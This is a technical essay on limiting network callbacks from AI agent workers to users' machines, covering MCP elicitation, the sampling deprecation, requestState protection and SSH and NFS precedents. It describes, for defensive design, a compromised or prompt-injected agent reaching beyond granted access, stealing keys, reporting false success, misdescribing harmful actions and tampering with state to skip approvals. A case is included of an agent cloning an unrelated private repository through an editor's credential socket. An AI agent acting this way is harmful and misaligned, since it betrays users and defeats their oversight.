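# Network access from AI agents to users' machines: which callbacks are needed and how to limit them

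## What a callback is and why it reverses trust

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, the model replies with the tool to use next, and the program runs that tool and returns the result. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. People use agents to repair software, query company databases and sort through documents. Much of this work happens away from the person who asked for it, on a rented machine in a data centre, on another company's server, or in a locked-down process on the person's own laptop.

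A callback is a request from the process doing the work to the user's machine that ordered it, the reverse of the usual direction. The process sometimes needs something that only the user's machine can supply. For example, a test suite may need a database that a developer runs locally, or a job may have to wait for the user to answer a question. Some jobs cannot continue without a callback, but it makes the user's machine serve a process that was deliberately isolated from it.

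### The parts, and three ways to arrange them

The language model runs on a model service, usually the AI company's own computers. The service takes in text and returns text, and has no direct access to the user's files. The loop that drives the agent is an ordinary program and can run almost anywhere. The client is the program on the user's side that starts the work. It holds the user's files and credentials and can show the user a question. A worker is any process that carries out part of the work for the client, such as a cloud machine that runs commands. A tool server offers the agent ready-made operations, such as searching support tickets, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to call external tools and data sources.

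In the simplest layout, everything except the model service runs on one laptop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run this way. The client and the loop are one program, and the worker is whatever command the model has just asked for, running in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox in which a command can change files only in the current project directory and can reach the network only through a Unix socket, a connection point that has a file path instead of a port number. At the other end of the socket, a proxy checks each requested domain against an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and asks the user about new ones. The user trusts the client and the operating system but does not have to trust the commands.

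In a second layout, the agent runs in the cloud while the user stays at the laptop. Claude Code on the web runs each session, including the agent loop and its commands, in a sandbox on a remote server. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials out of that sandbox. Git logs in to a proxy from the sandbox with a credential made for that purpose. The proxy attaches the real token only after checking the credential and the content of the request, for example that a push goes to the configured branch. The user therefore trusts the provider to guard the token, but the provider does not trust the code in the sandbox, and the user has no more reason than the provider to trust that code with access to the laptop.

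In the third layout, a hosted agent calls a company's private tools. The agent's loop runs at the AI provider, and the tool servers run inside the company's network, next to the databases they query. Anthropic's *Architecture and components* describes one such arrangement, in which the company runs a connector made by the network operator Cloudflare and, behind it, a proxy that routes each request to the right tool server. From the company's standpoint, the hosted agent is the worker and the tool servers are on the client's side, although MCP uses "client" for the calling side. The company has to trust Anthropic, which sends the requests. It doesn't have to trust Cloudflare with their content, because a second layer of encryption runs from Anthropic's systems to the company's proxy, and only the company holds the proxy's private key.

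### Who opens the connection and who sends the requests

Suppose a developer's laptop has the address 192.168.1.20 on a home network, and a database on it listens at 127.0.0.1, port 5432. A cloud worker at 198.51.100.10 needs to query that database but can't connect to it directly. Every machine uses the loopback address 127.0.0.1 to reach itself, so a worker that connects to it reaches only its own machine. The address 192.168.1.20 works only inside the home network, and many other homes use the same one. The home's public address, say 203.0.113.7, belongs to the router, which has no mapping for an incoming connection on port 5432 and therefore drops it.

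The connection works in the other direction, when the laptop connects from its own port 51000 to the worker's port 443. The router performs address translation by replacing the laptop's address and port with 203.0.113.7 and a port of its own, such as 62000, and recording the pairing. It then forwards to the laptop anything the worker sends back to port 62000 on that connection. An ordinary firewall also lets this traffic through because the laptop started the connection from inside the network.

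Once the connection is open, though, bytes can flow both ways, and either end can send the first request. The worker can send "run this query" over the connection the laptop opened. A program on the laptop reads the message, connects to 127.0.0.1:5432, and sends back the rows.

People often confuse the direction of a connection with the direction of the requests it carries, and the phrase "outbound only" adds to the confusion. Anthropic's tunnel documentation explains that the phrase describes only the connection. The connector opens an outbound connection on port 7844, so the company opens no inbound port, but Anthropic then sends tool requests in over that same connection. A security team that approves the tunnel because it is "outbound only" has not yet established what those requests may ask for.

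### How the trust turns round

A client hands work to a worker because the worker is more exposed or more expendable. The worker reads web pages and installs packages written by strangers, and someone can delete and replace it if something goes wrong. The boundary between the two is meant to keep the damage on the worker's side. In its secure deployment guide, Anthropic describes a security boundary as a line between components with different levels of trust, and suggests putting credentials and other sensitive resources on the opposite side from the agent.

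When a callback arrives, the client has to accept a message from across the boundary, interpret it, carry out the request with the user's own authority, and send the result back to the exposed side. This is inverted trust, because the client is temporarily acting as a server for the one party that the design assumed might be compromised. In the database example, the program on the laptop logs in on the worker's behalf, so the worker never learns the database password. The worker can still reach the database through that program, so hiding the password does not protect the data.

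Client programs also tend to make poor servers, because their developers built them to send requests rather than answer them. *Bidirectional Remote Procedure Call on RPC-over-RDMA Transports* (Lever, 2017), an internet standard about programs that call each other across a network, notes that clients might not be prepared for calls in the reverse direction, and that an unprepared client can lose its connection when one arrives. The standard therefore forbids reverse calls until the client has indicated that it can handle them.

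Many developers encounter this reversal of trust daily when they use Remote-SSH, an extension of Microsoft's code editor VS Code that lets a person at a laptop edit and run code on a remote machine. Microsoft advises using it only with secure machines that you trust and whose owner you trust. *Vibe Hacking*, by the security firm Calif, quotes the reason from the same notice: a compromised remote machine could use the connection to run code on the laptop. In an authorised test, Calif had taken over a supposedly isolated server and got from there into the internal network because a developer was using the server for remote work. A remote machine with an editor attached is not isolated from the laptop, but the firm notes that developers increasingly treat remote machines as sandboxes for AI agents, assuming that whatever happens there stays there.

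### What can turn a worker hostile

Prompt injection is the threat specific to agents. It occurs when text an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic gives the example of a code repository whose README contains unusual instructions, which the agent then incorporates into its actions. The model cannot reliably distinguish text it should obey from text it should only read, and an agent spends much of its time reading.

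An attacker who uses a malicious package doesn't need such a trick. The agent installs a library, and the library's code runs with the worker's permissions, though the model may do nothing wrong. A compromised host is worse, because an attacker who controls the machine the worker runs on also controls the worker's checks and logs. Sometimes there is no attacker, and the model mistakes the production database for the test one. These cases can look identical from the client's side. In each, a well-formed request that the user would have refused arrives from the expected worker with a valid credential.

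How much a hostile worker gains depends on the layout.

| Layout | What the worker can reach anyway | What a callback can add |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed commands on a laptop | The project directory and the allowed domains | Services on the laptop that run outside the sandbox with the user's rights |
| Cloud agent working for a laptop | Its copy of the code, and pushes to the configured branch | The laptop's files and logins, and any private network the laptop is on |
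| Hosted agent with private tools | Whatever the session already contains | Every operation the reachable tool servers offer, under the company's credentials |

Sandboxing limits what a successful prompt injection can do, but Anthropic overstated this in the 2025 announcement when it wrote that the injection is "fully" isolated. The announcement is right that a sandbox needs both network and file limits. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the user's SSH keys, and without file limits, it could break out of the sandbox and gain network access. Anthropic is more careful in its deployment guide, where it says that an agent can send data to any domain on the allowlist. The default proxy also relies on the hostname supplied by the code inside the sandbox and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so that code may be able to reach other hosts behind an allowed name. Every callback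 adds another path through the isolation. If a callback requires a listener, a program that waits on a port or socket for others to connect, web pages in the user's own browser may also be able to reach it.

### Older protocols with the same problem

This problem predates AI. The File Transfer Protocol (FTP) uses one connection for commands and another for files, and in its original "active" mode the server opens the second one. Bellovin (1994) explained in *Firewall-Friendly FTP* that most client programs picked a new port for every transfer and told the server to connect there. A simple firewall could allow this only by admitting incoming connections to unpredictable ports. Many administrators blocked only the ports below 1024, which left risky services on higher ports exposed. Bellovin recommended the protocol's existing "passive" mode, in which the server opens a port and announces it,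 and the client connects. He answered the objection that this merely moves the problem to the server's firewall by arguing that there are far fewer servers than clients and that server operators can secure their machines individually.

In passive mode the client opens the data connection, but the server chooses the destination, because its reply contains an address and a port and clients connected to whatever the reply named. The 2020 advisory *trusting FTP PASV responses*, for the widely used transfer program curl, acknowledges that a malicious server could name another machine that only the client could reach, and so probe private services. The flaw had existed for as long as curl had supported FTP. Since version 7.74.0, curl ignores the address in the reply by default. The project rated the severity low, which seems fair for a file transfer, but this kind of flaw matters more when the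 client is inside a company network and an agent is at the other end.

The Network File System (NFS), which lets computers share files over a network, has callbacks in the full sense. In version 4.0, a server can delegate a file to a client, which then works on it without checking with the server each time. When another client wants the file, the server has to recall the delegation by opening its own connection to an address the first client has given it. Clients behind address translation had trouble even naming that address. In *getting a callback ip address for nfsv4 client*, a discussion among developers of the FreeBSD operating system, one participant points out that the obvious lookups would return a useless 192.168 address. Haynes and Noveck (2015), in *Network File System (NFS) Version 4 Protocol*, deal with firewalls by ensuring that correct operation never depends on callbacks.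 The server first sends an empty test call. If the call fails, the server grants no delegations, and the client keeps working, but more slowly.

NFS version 4.1 changed which side opens the connection for callbacks. *NFSv4 Session Extensions* (Talpey, 2005) had proposed that the client open it, both for security and to work with firewalls. In the finished standard, *Network File System (NFS) Version 4 Minor Version 1 Protocol* (Shepler, 2010), the client creates connections and lets the server send callbacks over them. The standard also distinguishes a channel, which is the direction in which requests travel, from the underlying connection.

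The new arrangement has drawbacks. Lever points out that if the connection breaks, a server that cannot open a connection to the client must wait for the client to reconnect, and its callback may time out in the meantime. A client should therefore keep a connection open for as long as it holds delegated files. One feature of 4.1, parallel NFS, does not work without the callback channel, whereas callbacks were always optional in 4.0. The redesign also left the server's authority over the client unchanged. This is tolerable for NFS because a client normally trusts the server that stores its files. If a client uses a worker because it does not trust that worker, the same redesign lets them connect but does not protect the client.

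SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, is the closest parallel. Its companion program ssh-agent (which is not an AI agent) holds a user's private keys and signs login requests with them. With agent forwarding switched on, programs on a remote host can ask the ssh-agent on the user's laptop for signatures, but the keys stay on the laptop. Miller's *SSH agent restriction* describes a typical attack in which the user forwards to a host that an attacker controls, and the attacker gains full use of the keys and logs in to other machines.

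Miller's first advice is to avoid forwarding and use an option called ProxyJump. The laptop's connection then passes through the intermediate host, but the login takes place between the laptop and the final destination, so the intermediate host has no reason to call back. For users who still need forwarding, version 8.9 of OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, added a way to limit where a key works. A user can restrict a key to logging in to one named host, or to going through that host to a second one under a particular username, and ssh-agent refuses all other uses. An attacker on a permitted host can still do whatever the key allows through that host, and can let other machines use the key this way too, but cannot forge the final destination.

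Software can drop even a well-designed limit when sending it to another machine. Corgea's *Invoking agent constraints dropped when forwarding keys* describes a 2026 flaw in an SSH library for the Go programming language. When a program used the library to add a key to a remote ssh-agent, the library omitted the key's destination limits without warning, so the key worked without restriction.

### Four ways to limit a callback

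For the laptop database, a reasonable grant might limit the destination to 127.0.0.1:5432, the operation to reading the test tables, the identity to the worker of one session, and the duration to the length of that session.

The destination is the address, port, file or other resource that the callback may reach, and the important thing is who sets it. curl's fix stopped the remote server from choosing the address, although the server still picks the port. If a callback lets the worker supply any address, the worker can reach whatever the laptop can reach.

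A limit on operation restricts what the caller may do once it connects. Permission to connect to a database usually allows any command the login can run, including deletion. The git proxy in the cloud layout is narrower, because it reads each request and can reject a push to the wrong branch. OpenSSH's restricted keys are narrower still. According to Miller, they work only for user logins, because ssh-agent must be able to read what it signs to check it, and other kinds of signature lack the information it needs.

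Identity and duration are easier to overlook, and both mattered in a case from February 2026. In *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026), a developer describes running OpenClaw, an agent he instructs over WhatsApp, day and night on a Raspberry Pi computer. He had given it a GitHub token for a single repository and had switched SSH agent forwarding off. As a test, he asked it to copy an unrelated private repository, but it failed. He then connected to the Pi from VS Code to debug something else and repeated the request, and this time the agent copied the repository.

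The editor had placed a Unix socket on the remote machine through which git could get the developer's GitHub login. Any process running under his user account could use the socket, including the agent's session. Restricting access by user account is a weak check on identity because it distinguishes between users of the machine but not between the developer and his agent. OpenSSH identifies permitted hosts by their cryptographic keys, which is much stronger but still doesn't distinguish between programs on the same host.

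Nobody had decided how long the access should last either, and it was available only while the editor window was open. The demonstration covers one person's setup, but the two attempts differed only in whether VS Code was connected, and the error message from the first included the name of the editor's socket, so there is little doubt about the cause. His more dependable remedies are to sign out of GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant whose login set up the credential helper, or to keep agents on a separate machine.

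An expiry time would have shortened the attacker's opportunity but not removed it. SSH has long let users set an expiry time on a key or require confirmation for every use, but Miller reports that few people do either. He adds that confirmation is fairly easy to abuse, because an attacker who knows when the user is likely to be logging in somewhere can time a request to match, and the pop-up doesn't show which host the login is for.

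## Listing the callbacks and deciding which are needed

Some callbacks are unnecessary and can be left out rather than limited. A developer who says that an agent "needs access to my laptop" usually means that it needs several smaller things, such as an answer to a question, one file and a database query. Most of these do not need a connection into the laptop, but that only becomes clear once someone lists them separately.

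### Drawing up the list

The list has one line for each exact resource the worker may ask for during the job. "Read open tickets in the billing project" is a useful entry, whereas "tracker access" is too vague to judge. Many entries come from the project's own settings, such as databases in test configurations and local programs in build scripts. A trial run with all callbacks switched off can reveal others, because any step that stalls or fails may need a callback. If the job finishes anyway, the callbacks are convenient but not needed.

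Five questions then apply to each line:

1. What data crosses, and in which direction?
2. Could the client hand it over when the job starts?
3. Could the worker put its question in a reply to a request the client has already made?
4. Could someone other than the user's machine supply it?
5. What could a hostile worker do with it?

A callback needs a path into the machine only if the client cannot supply in advance what the worker needs, the worker cannot ask for it in a reply, and nobody else can provide it. The questions about data and hostile workers are for deciding whether to answer the request at all. They matter even when there is no path, because a request for a password is just as dangerous in a reply.

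When a worker asks in a reply, it responds to the client's tool call by saying that it cannot finish without a certain piece of information. The client gets the information and repeats the call with the answer attached. MCP calls this pattern multi round-trip requests. In principle, almost anything could be sent this way, including a database query, so the choice should depend on whether the pattern suits the job. It works well for questions to a person, because people are slow to answer and the worker asks them rarely. A test suite that sends thousands of queries through an ordinary database driver needs a live connection instead.

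### Ten requests from one cloud agent

Suppose a developer asks a cloud coding agent to fix a billing bug. The agent's sandbox holds a copy of the code. The bug report is in an issue tracker reachable only from the company's network. The developer's laptop is on that network, runs a test database, and has a test phone plugged in.

| Callback | What crosses | Supply at the start? | Ask in a reply? | Another supplier? | What a hostile worker could do | Path needed |
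|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of an action | A description; yes or no | Partly, as standing rules | Yes | No | Describe a harmful action as harmless | None |
| Missing parameter | A question; a short answer | If someone foresees it | Yes | Sometimes, a settings file | Ask for a password | None |
| Model completion | A prompt; generated text | No | Yes | A model service | Spend the user's budget, extract private context | None |
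| List of project folders | Folder paths | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Learn usernames and project names | None |
| Logs and progress | Text from the worker | No | Yes, no answer needed | A logging service | Flood the log or plant instructions in it | None |
| Notice that a long job has finished | A job number and status | No | Yes, when the client checks | E-mail or chat | Report a false success | None |
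| Sign-in redirect | A short-lived code | Sometimes, as a token | No | A hosted sign-in page | Request wider permissions than the job needs | A brief local listener at most |
| Query to the private tracker | Search terms; tickets | Yes, for a known ticket | Poorly, for repeated searches | A tool server on the company network | Read or change whatever the login allows | Into the company network |
| Query to the test database | SQL; rows | Often, as a copy | Poorly, for a test suite | Rarely | Read or delete whatever the login allows | To one port on the laptop |
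| Command run on the laptop | A command; its output | No | Yes, with the same danger | Sometimes, a build machine | Anything the user's account can do | To a program that runs chosen commands |

The first six need no path into the laptop, and the sign-in needs at most a listener that runs for a minute or two. The last three can need network access to the laptop, but each has an alternative that is good enough for many jobs.

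### Questions for the user

The user cannot give approval entirely at the start, because they do not yet know what the agent will propose, but approval fits easily into a reply. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the 2026-07-28 version gives the example of a tool that pauses, sends the question "Delete 3 files?" and receives a yes or no. The new version also requires that a server send questions only while it is handling a client's request, which earlier versions only recommended. Every question therefore results from something the user or the agent started.

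The old arrangement was an obstacle for at least one company that wanted approvals. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post, the head of product at the database company Supabase explains that its tool server keeps no sessions, so it could not easily ask users questions. Now that replies can carry questions, the server can ask before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data.

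An approval restrains a hostile worker only if something outside the worker enforces it. If the sandbox already holds a credential that can delete the files, the worker can delete them without asking, or even after a refusal. In the billing case, the git proxy outside the sandbox should hold back a push until the developer approves it, and the approval window should show the actual change rather than the worker's description of it.

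Missing parameters, such as the name of the release branch, are easier to handle. The developer can supply them at the start, or the worker can ask for them in a reply. The client should show which worker is asking and should never send a password in response.

### Roots, sampling and logging in MCP

Early versions of MCP had standard features for three more rows of the table: project folders, model completions and logs. In 2026 the project decided that none of the three was worth keeping in the protocol.

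Roots let a server ask the client which directories the user is working in. The client replies with a list of file addresses, such as the one for `/home/user/projects/my-app`. The Model Context Protocol specification calls the list "informational guidance" and does not require servers to stay within those directories. A server on the same laptop can still open any file its own permissions allow. The list is nearly useless to the cloud agent because the paths refer to a disk that the sandbox cannot read.

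Sampling let a server ask the client for text generated by the client's language model. A server that needed to summarise a document could send the client a prompt and get the summary back without its own model. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) leaves the choice of model to the client and recommends that a person be able to refuse each request, edit the prompt and check the result before the server receives it.

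Logging let a server send the client structured messages with a severity level, such as a warning that a search had timed out. The client doesn't need to answer these messages, so they are the least demanding of the three. Progress reports are a separate feature, which MCP has kept. A server sends them on the response to the request they concern.

SEP-2577, a Model Context Protocol enhancement proposal from April 2026, deprecated all three features, meaning they still work but new software should not adopt them. Its first reason is that few clients supported roots or sampling, and few servers relied on roots. The second is the work of implementing the features, which was greatest for sampling. A client had to build approval screens, choose between models, handle the security problems and, after a later addition, manage a loop in which the model could call tools.

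The proposal also gives an alternative for each feature. A client can pass folders as ordinary tool parameters or put them in the server's settings. A server can call a model provider directly. It can write logs to standard error, the text stream where programs normally report problems, or send them through OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software.

Security is the last reason, and sampling raised the most concern. A server's prompt could inject instructions into the client's model or extract private data from it. One sampling option let a server ask the client to include context from every other connected server, although the client could refuse. Roots revealed the layout of the user's disk, which could help a malicious server look for files outside the intended folders. The proposal treats logging as a minor risk.

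Outside counts support the claim about adoption, though they contain some errors. PyPI's *MCP Client Capabilities*, a community index of 39 client programs, lists seven as supporting sampling and ten as supporting roots. It lists the agent goose as lacking sampling, but an article from the payments company Block's blog, republished by O'Reilly, demonstrates sampling with goose. An unofficial but sourced table in modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Clients* covers five well-known clients and shows sampling as documented only for VS Code. The project has no shared usage data of its own, according to the Model Context Protocol policy on retiring features.

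Low adoption is weak evidence that nobody needed the features. Server developers avoid features that most clients lack, so client developers have little reason to add them. MCP kept elicitation, its term for asking the user a question, even though the same index marks only eleven clients as supporting it. The available substitutes explain why MCP kept elicitation better than adoption does. A tool parameter can replace roots and a call to a model provider can replace sampling, but only the user can give the user's approval.

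MCP's redesign is stronger evidence that these requests don't need a standing channel back to the client. Servers used to send them over a stream that the client held open. Connections under the 2026-07-28 version have no such channel. A server that tries the old method gets an error, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a page for users of the official Python library. The server can still put a request for folders or a completion in a reply. The project made this change mainly so that any copy of a server could handle any request, so it shows that the arrangement works but not that it is safe.

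The retirement policy gives existing software at least twelve months to adapt, starting from the release of the version that deprecates a feature. The version that deprecated roots, sampling and logging came out on 28 July 2026, so the maintainers could first drop them in a version released on or after 28 July 2027. They may also keep the features longer or restore them. They can shorten the period, to no less than ninety days, only for an active security risk that they cannot fix in place.

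### Whether sampling deserves to survive

The case for sampling is better than its adoption suggests. The Block article describes Council of Mine, a server that stages a debate among nine invented characters. Each debate takes 19 completions: nine opinions, nine votes and a summary. These all go through the user's existing model connection, so the server's developer needs no key and pays no model bill. If the user switches models, the server uses the new one.

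cappylab, which makes a server for the chat service Discord, uses sampling for five tools, including summaries and sentiment analysis. It points out that if a server called a model itself, the client could not count the cost against each user's budget. Vaz, an engineer at the software company SmartBear, adds that users can't see, edit or reject what such a server sends to a model. With sampling, they at least have a place to do so.

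That control is hard to use in practice. A user who reviewed every prompt and response in one Council of Mine debate would have to make 38 decisions, and most people would soon approve them without reading. A hostile server could request many more completions at the user's expense. The specification only recommends rate limits, so protection depends on each client's developer. *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide (Jaiswal, 2026), describes sampling as a "reverse dependency" that complicated trust boundaries, and any callback inverts trust in the same way.

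Direct calls to a provider create their own security problems, which SEP-2577 understates by claiming that deprecation introduces no new security concerns. Each server now needs a key that someone could steal, and the server may send the user's text to a company the user did not choose. In *MCP Is Growing Up*, Jones (2026) lists sampling as one of her favourite MCP features but still supports the narrower protocol. She acknowledges "a real tradeoff", because servers tied to a provider are harder to move between models.

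The replacement is clearly better for the billing agent, whose loop already has a model. A tracker tool can return the text of a long ticket for the agent to summarize in its next step, so neither sampling nor a second key is necessary. If a tool needs its own model, its operator should give it a separate key with a spending cap. Giving it the developer's key would be worse than sampling, because a stolen key can be used outside the session without the client detecting it.

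The people who lose most are hobbyists and small teams whose servers request many separate completions for users who already pay for a model. They can keep using sampling for now, preferably with a client that limits requests and total cost. They don't need to open a network path for this, because the prompt still travels in a reply.

### Finished jobs and sign-ins

A worker doesn't need to connect back to the laptop to report that a long job has finished, because the laptop can check for itself. In MCP's Tasks extension, an optional addition for long jobs, the server returns a task number and suggests how often to check it. The client then asks for the status at that interval. If the laptop goes to sleep, it can resume checking with the same number when it wakes. Checking every 30 seconds delays the news by 15 seconds on average, which hardly matters for a job that takes an hour.

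A newer Events extension notifies clients of changes as they happen. The Model Context Protocol support list gives three delivery modes: poll, push and webhook. A webhook is a request that the server sends to a web address registered in advance, so it needs a receiver that the server can reach. A laptop behind a home router is a poor choice, but a company can receive webhooks on a server it already exposes to the internet and have the laptop collect them from there. In any case, the developer should not rely on the notice alone, since a hostile worker can report success after doing nothing, and an independent test run is better evidence.

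A sign-in is different because a program on the laptop may have to listen for a connection. Suppose a command-line program needs permission to use the tracker. It opens the tracker's login page in the developer's browser and starts a listener on a loopback address. After the login, the tracker redirects the browser to that address with a short-lived code, which the program exchanges for an access token. The connection comes from the developer's own browser on the same machine, so the laptop doesn't have to accept connections from outside. The listener can close after one valid request, but until then it needs protection from other web pages.

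The cloud worker can't use that listener, because only the laptop can reach it. If the agent's provider needs the token, it can use a redirect address on its own public site. MCP also has a URL mode for elicitation, listed in Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*. In this mode, the server gives the client a web page to open, and the user signs in there. With either method, the laptop needs no listener.

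### The tracker, the database and the laptop itself

If the agent needs only the ticket that describes the bug, the developer can paste it into the task. A network path to the tracker becomes worthwhile when the agent has to search old tickets for similar failures and can't know in advance which ones matter. Even then, the laptop is a bad relay because it sleeps and can reach much more of the company network than the tracker. A tool server beside the tracker, with a login that can only read the billing project, exposes less of the network. The company can connect that server to a hosted agent through an outbound tunnel, such as the one Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes as a research preview.

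The tool server should not trust the queries it receives, even if the company trusts the agent's provider, because anyone who can file a ticket can put a prompt injection in it. *MCP Security Considerations* (Syed, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, requires servers to treat every tool parameter as untrusted. It warns that if a tool fetches any web address it is given, an attacker can direct it to internal services. A tool that accepts a ticket number gives an attacker much less control over what it does.

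The test database often needs no callback either. If setup scripts can build it, the worker can run them to create its own copy in the sandbox. If the bug depends on particular records, the developer can upload a small extract with the personal details removed. A callback makes sense when the database is too large to copy and the job needs a few hundred rows that nobody can pick out beforehand, or when the fault appears only in the database's current state. Confidentiality is a poor reason to prefer a callback, because every row the worker reads still leaves the laptop. A rule against uploading the data will usually forbid remote queries too.

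Most commands can run in the sandbox, and a rented build machine can handle some that need another operating system. The test phone is a better reason to connect to the laptop, because the phone is attached to it. The list should then include "install this build on the test phone and return its log", which a small program on the laptop can do without accepting any other instruction.

"Run a command on the laptop" gives the worker far more access. A worker that can run any command under the developer's account can list the project folders, query the database, and search the tracker over the company network. It can also read saved passwords, which aren't listed anywhere else in the inventory. Limits on the other nine callbacks achieve little once the worker has this one. The worker has just as much access if the laptop receives the command in a reply and accepts no incoming connection.

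## Getting answers from the client without connecting to it

With MCP's multi round-trip requests, a worker puts its question in a reply to the client, which can decline to answer. Some AI providers do something similar for code that runs in their sandboxes. If a job takes hours, the client can poll for its status. The client opens every connection in these designs, so the user's machine needs no listener or tunnel, but the client still has to judge what the worker asks for.

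### Confirming a deletion in two calls

Suppose the billing agent calls a tool that clears out old invoice exports. Without the version and metadata fields that MCP also requires, the first message is:

```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_exports",
    "arguments": { "month": "2026-03" }
  }
}
```

The server finds three files for that month but doesn't delete them yet. It replies with a question:

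```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_deletion": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Permanently remove 3 invoice exports from March 2026?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "delete": { "type": "boolean" } }
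          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k7Xw…"
  }
}
```

This reply ends the first request. The client shows the question to the developer, who agrees, and then sends a new request:

```json
{
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_exports",
    "arguments": { "month": "2026-03" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_deletion": { "action": "accept", "content": { "delete": true } }
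    },
    "requestState": "k7Xw…"
  }
}
```

The server deletes the files and returns a result of type "complete". It has to check both the action and the form's contents, because "accept" means only that the developer submitted the form, which may contain a "no". The other possible actions are "decline", when the developer explicitly refuses, and "cancel", when the developer closes the window without choosing.

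The `requestState` string holds whatever the server needs to resume, such as the names of the three files. The client must return it unchanged and must not try to read it. Any copy of the server can handle the second request because the message contains everything it needs.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) lets a server ask questions only in reply to a tool call, a request to read a resource or a request for a prompt template. The server may send only the kinds of question that the client has declared it supports, so a client that declares only elicitation should never receive a request for a model completion or a folder list. The server also can't assume that the client will return with an answer, and if the developer ignores the question, the files stay where they are.

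A tool can request more input when one answer leads to another question. *SEP-2322* (Roth and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced the pattern, gives the example of closing a bug report. The server prompts the developer for how the bug was resolved, the developer chooses "Duplicate", and the server then prompts for the original report. The server stores the first answer in `requestState`, so it keeps nothing in its own memory between rounds.

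### Why MCP gave up the held-open stream

Before the 2026-07-28 version, the server left the first request unfinished and sent its question over a stream, a long HTTP response that it could keep adding messages to. The client answered in a separate request. The laptop didn't accept incoming connections under that design either, so the change makes no difference to a firewall.

The difficulty was on the server's side, because large services run many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which sends each request to one of them. Copy A might send the question and copy B receive the answer, with no record of the question. Roth and McCaffrey describe two remedies. The copies could share a database, which is expensive for something as simple as a weather tool, or the load balancer could keep sending each client to the same copy, which loses the unfinished work if that copy fails. Either way,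 a copy had to stay in memory for a person who might answer days later or never. A two-way stream would have had the same trouble with long-lived connections, so the proposal rejected that too.

The new pattern makes more work for developers. A tool's code used to pause for the answer and then carry on. Now it returns, and starts again from the top when the client repeats the call. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, considers rewriting tools this way the hardest part of the migration. The client also resends all the arguments each time, which matters if one is a large file.

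The client gains control over timing because the server has no open channel for further questions between the two calls. This helps little if the client answers everything automatically, and the protocol lets a server keep asking indefinitely. The official Python library repeats calls automatically, up to a maximum number of rounds. According to Model Context Protocol, a developer can take over that loop to log every question, refuse certain kinds or limit the total time. A client that works with an untrusted server should do all three.

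### Protecting the state and the answer

The server gives `requestState` to a client it doesn't control, and the client can alter the string if it is only encoded text. In Körbächer's example, the server sends a state that means "step 1, delete files a, b and c". The client changes it to "step 2, delete /etc/passwd", and the server resumes at step 2 as if the user had already agreed. The sample `requestState` in the release-candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) has this weakness because it is ordinary base64, which anyone can decode to a step number and three file names.

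Most of the danger in a callback comes from the worker, but here the server needs protection from its caller. If a company's tool server takes calls from a hosted agent, a compromised program on the agent's side could edit the state and skip the company's approval step.

The final specification therefore requires servers to treat returned state as if it came from an attacker. If the state affects permissions, access to resources or what the tool does, the server must protect it with a keyed checksum or encryption that detects changes, and must reject any state that fails the check. Model Context Protocol also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the protected state. State created for deleting March's exports then can't be used to delete April's, and another user can't use it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*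 explains that the Python library protects the state automatically.

A sealed state does not prove that a person said yes, because the client writes the answer, and a compromised client can write "accept" without showing anyone the question. If the server's operator can't trust the client to report the user's answer, the user has to confirm somewhere the client doesn't control, such as a web page where the user is logged in.

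Repeating the call can also make the server carry out an operation twice. If the connection breaks after the server completes a payment but before the result arrives, the client has to send the request again with a new number under the new version, according to Model Context Protocol's list of changes. The server then receives a second valid request with the same answer and the same sealed state, and it may pay twice. An expiry time shortens the period in which this can happen but doesn't prevent it. The server should put a unique identifier in the state, record it together with the payment, and return the stored result if the identifier arrives again. It needs this storage only for operations that are unsafe to repeat. The tool's code restarts from the top, so it should also do nothing irreversible before it asks its question.

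### Questions from a hostile server

A client may be connected to a dozen servers at once. If an unknown weather server asks the developer to confirm a GitHub username, the request can easily look as though it came from GitHub's server. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the client to show which server sent the request, offer clear ways to decline and cancel, and let the user review an answer before sending it. The client should take the displayed name from its own settings, because a hostile server can report any name for itself.

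Servers must not use forms to ask for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, but a hostile server can ignore this rule and ask for a "deployment phrase" to get the developer to paste in a key. A client can catch careless attempts by rejecting forms with suspicious field names. After that, the defence depends on the person reading the question. A client that lets the model fill in the form removes that defence, and the model's context may already contain a key from a configuration file it read a few steps earlier.

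Servers should request secrets through MCP's URL mode, where the user types them into a web page. The client must show the whole address and get explicit consent before opening the page. It must not fetch the page in advance, and must use a browser window that neither the client nor the model can read. This keeps the secret out of the model's context and the client's logs, but the server still receives whatever the user types on its page. If the user instead signs in on a third party's own site, the server gets a token with limited permissions and never receives the password.

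URL mode also allows a new kind of phishing. Model Context Protocol describes a user, Alice, who starts a sign-in on an honest server and sends the resulting link to another user, Bob. Bob thinks he is connecting his own account and completes the sign-in. The server then attaches Bob's access to Alice's session. To prevent this, the server has to check that the person who opens the page also started the request, for example by comparing the login in the browser with the login used for the tool call.

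The Agent Client Protocol (2026), which connects code editors to coding agents, adopted the same two modes as MCP, forms and web pages, in July. The hosting company Vercel notes that the choice between them often depends on which mode a client supports. If a client can't ask the user at all, a tool that needs confirmation should refuse to act, as Körbächer advises, rather than delete without it.

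### Code that pauses in a hosted sandbox

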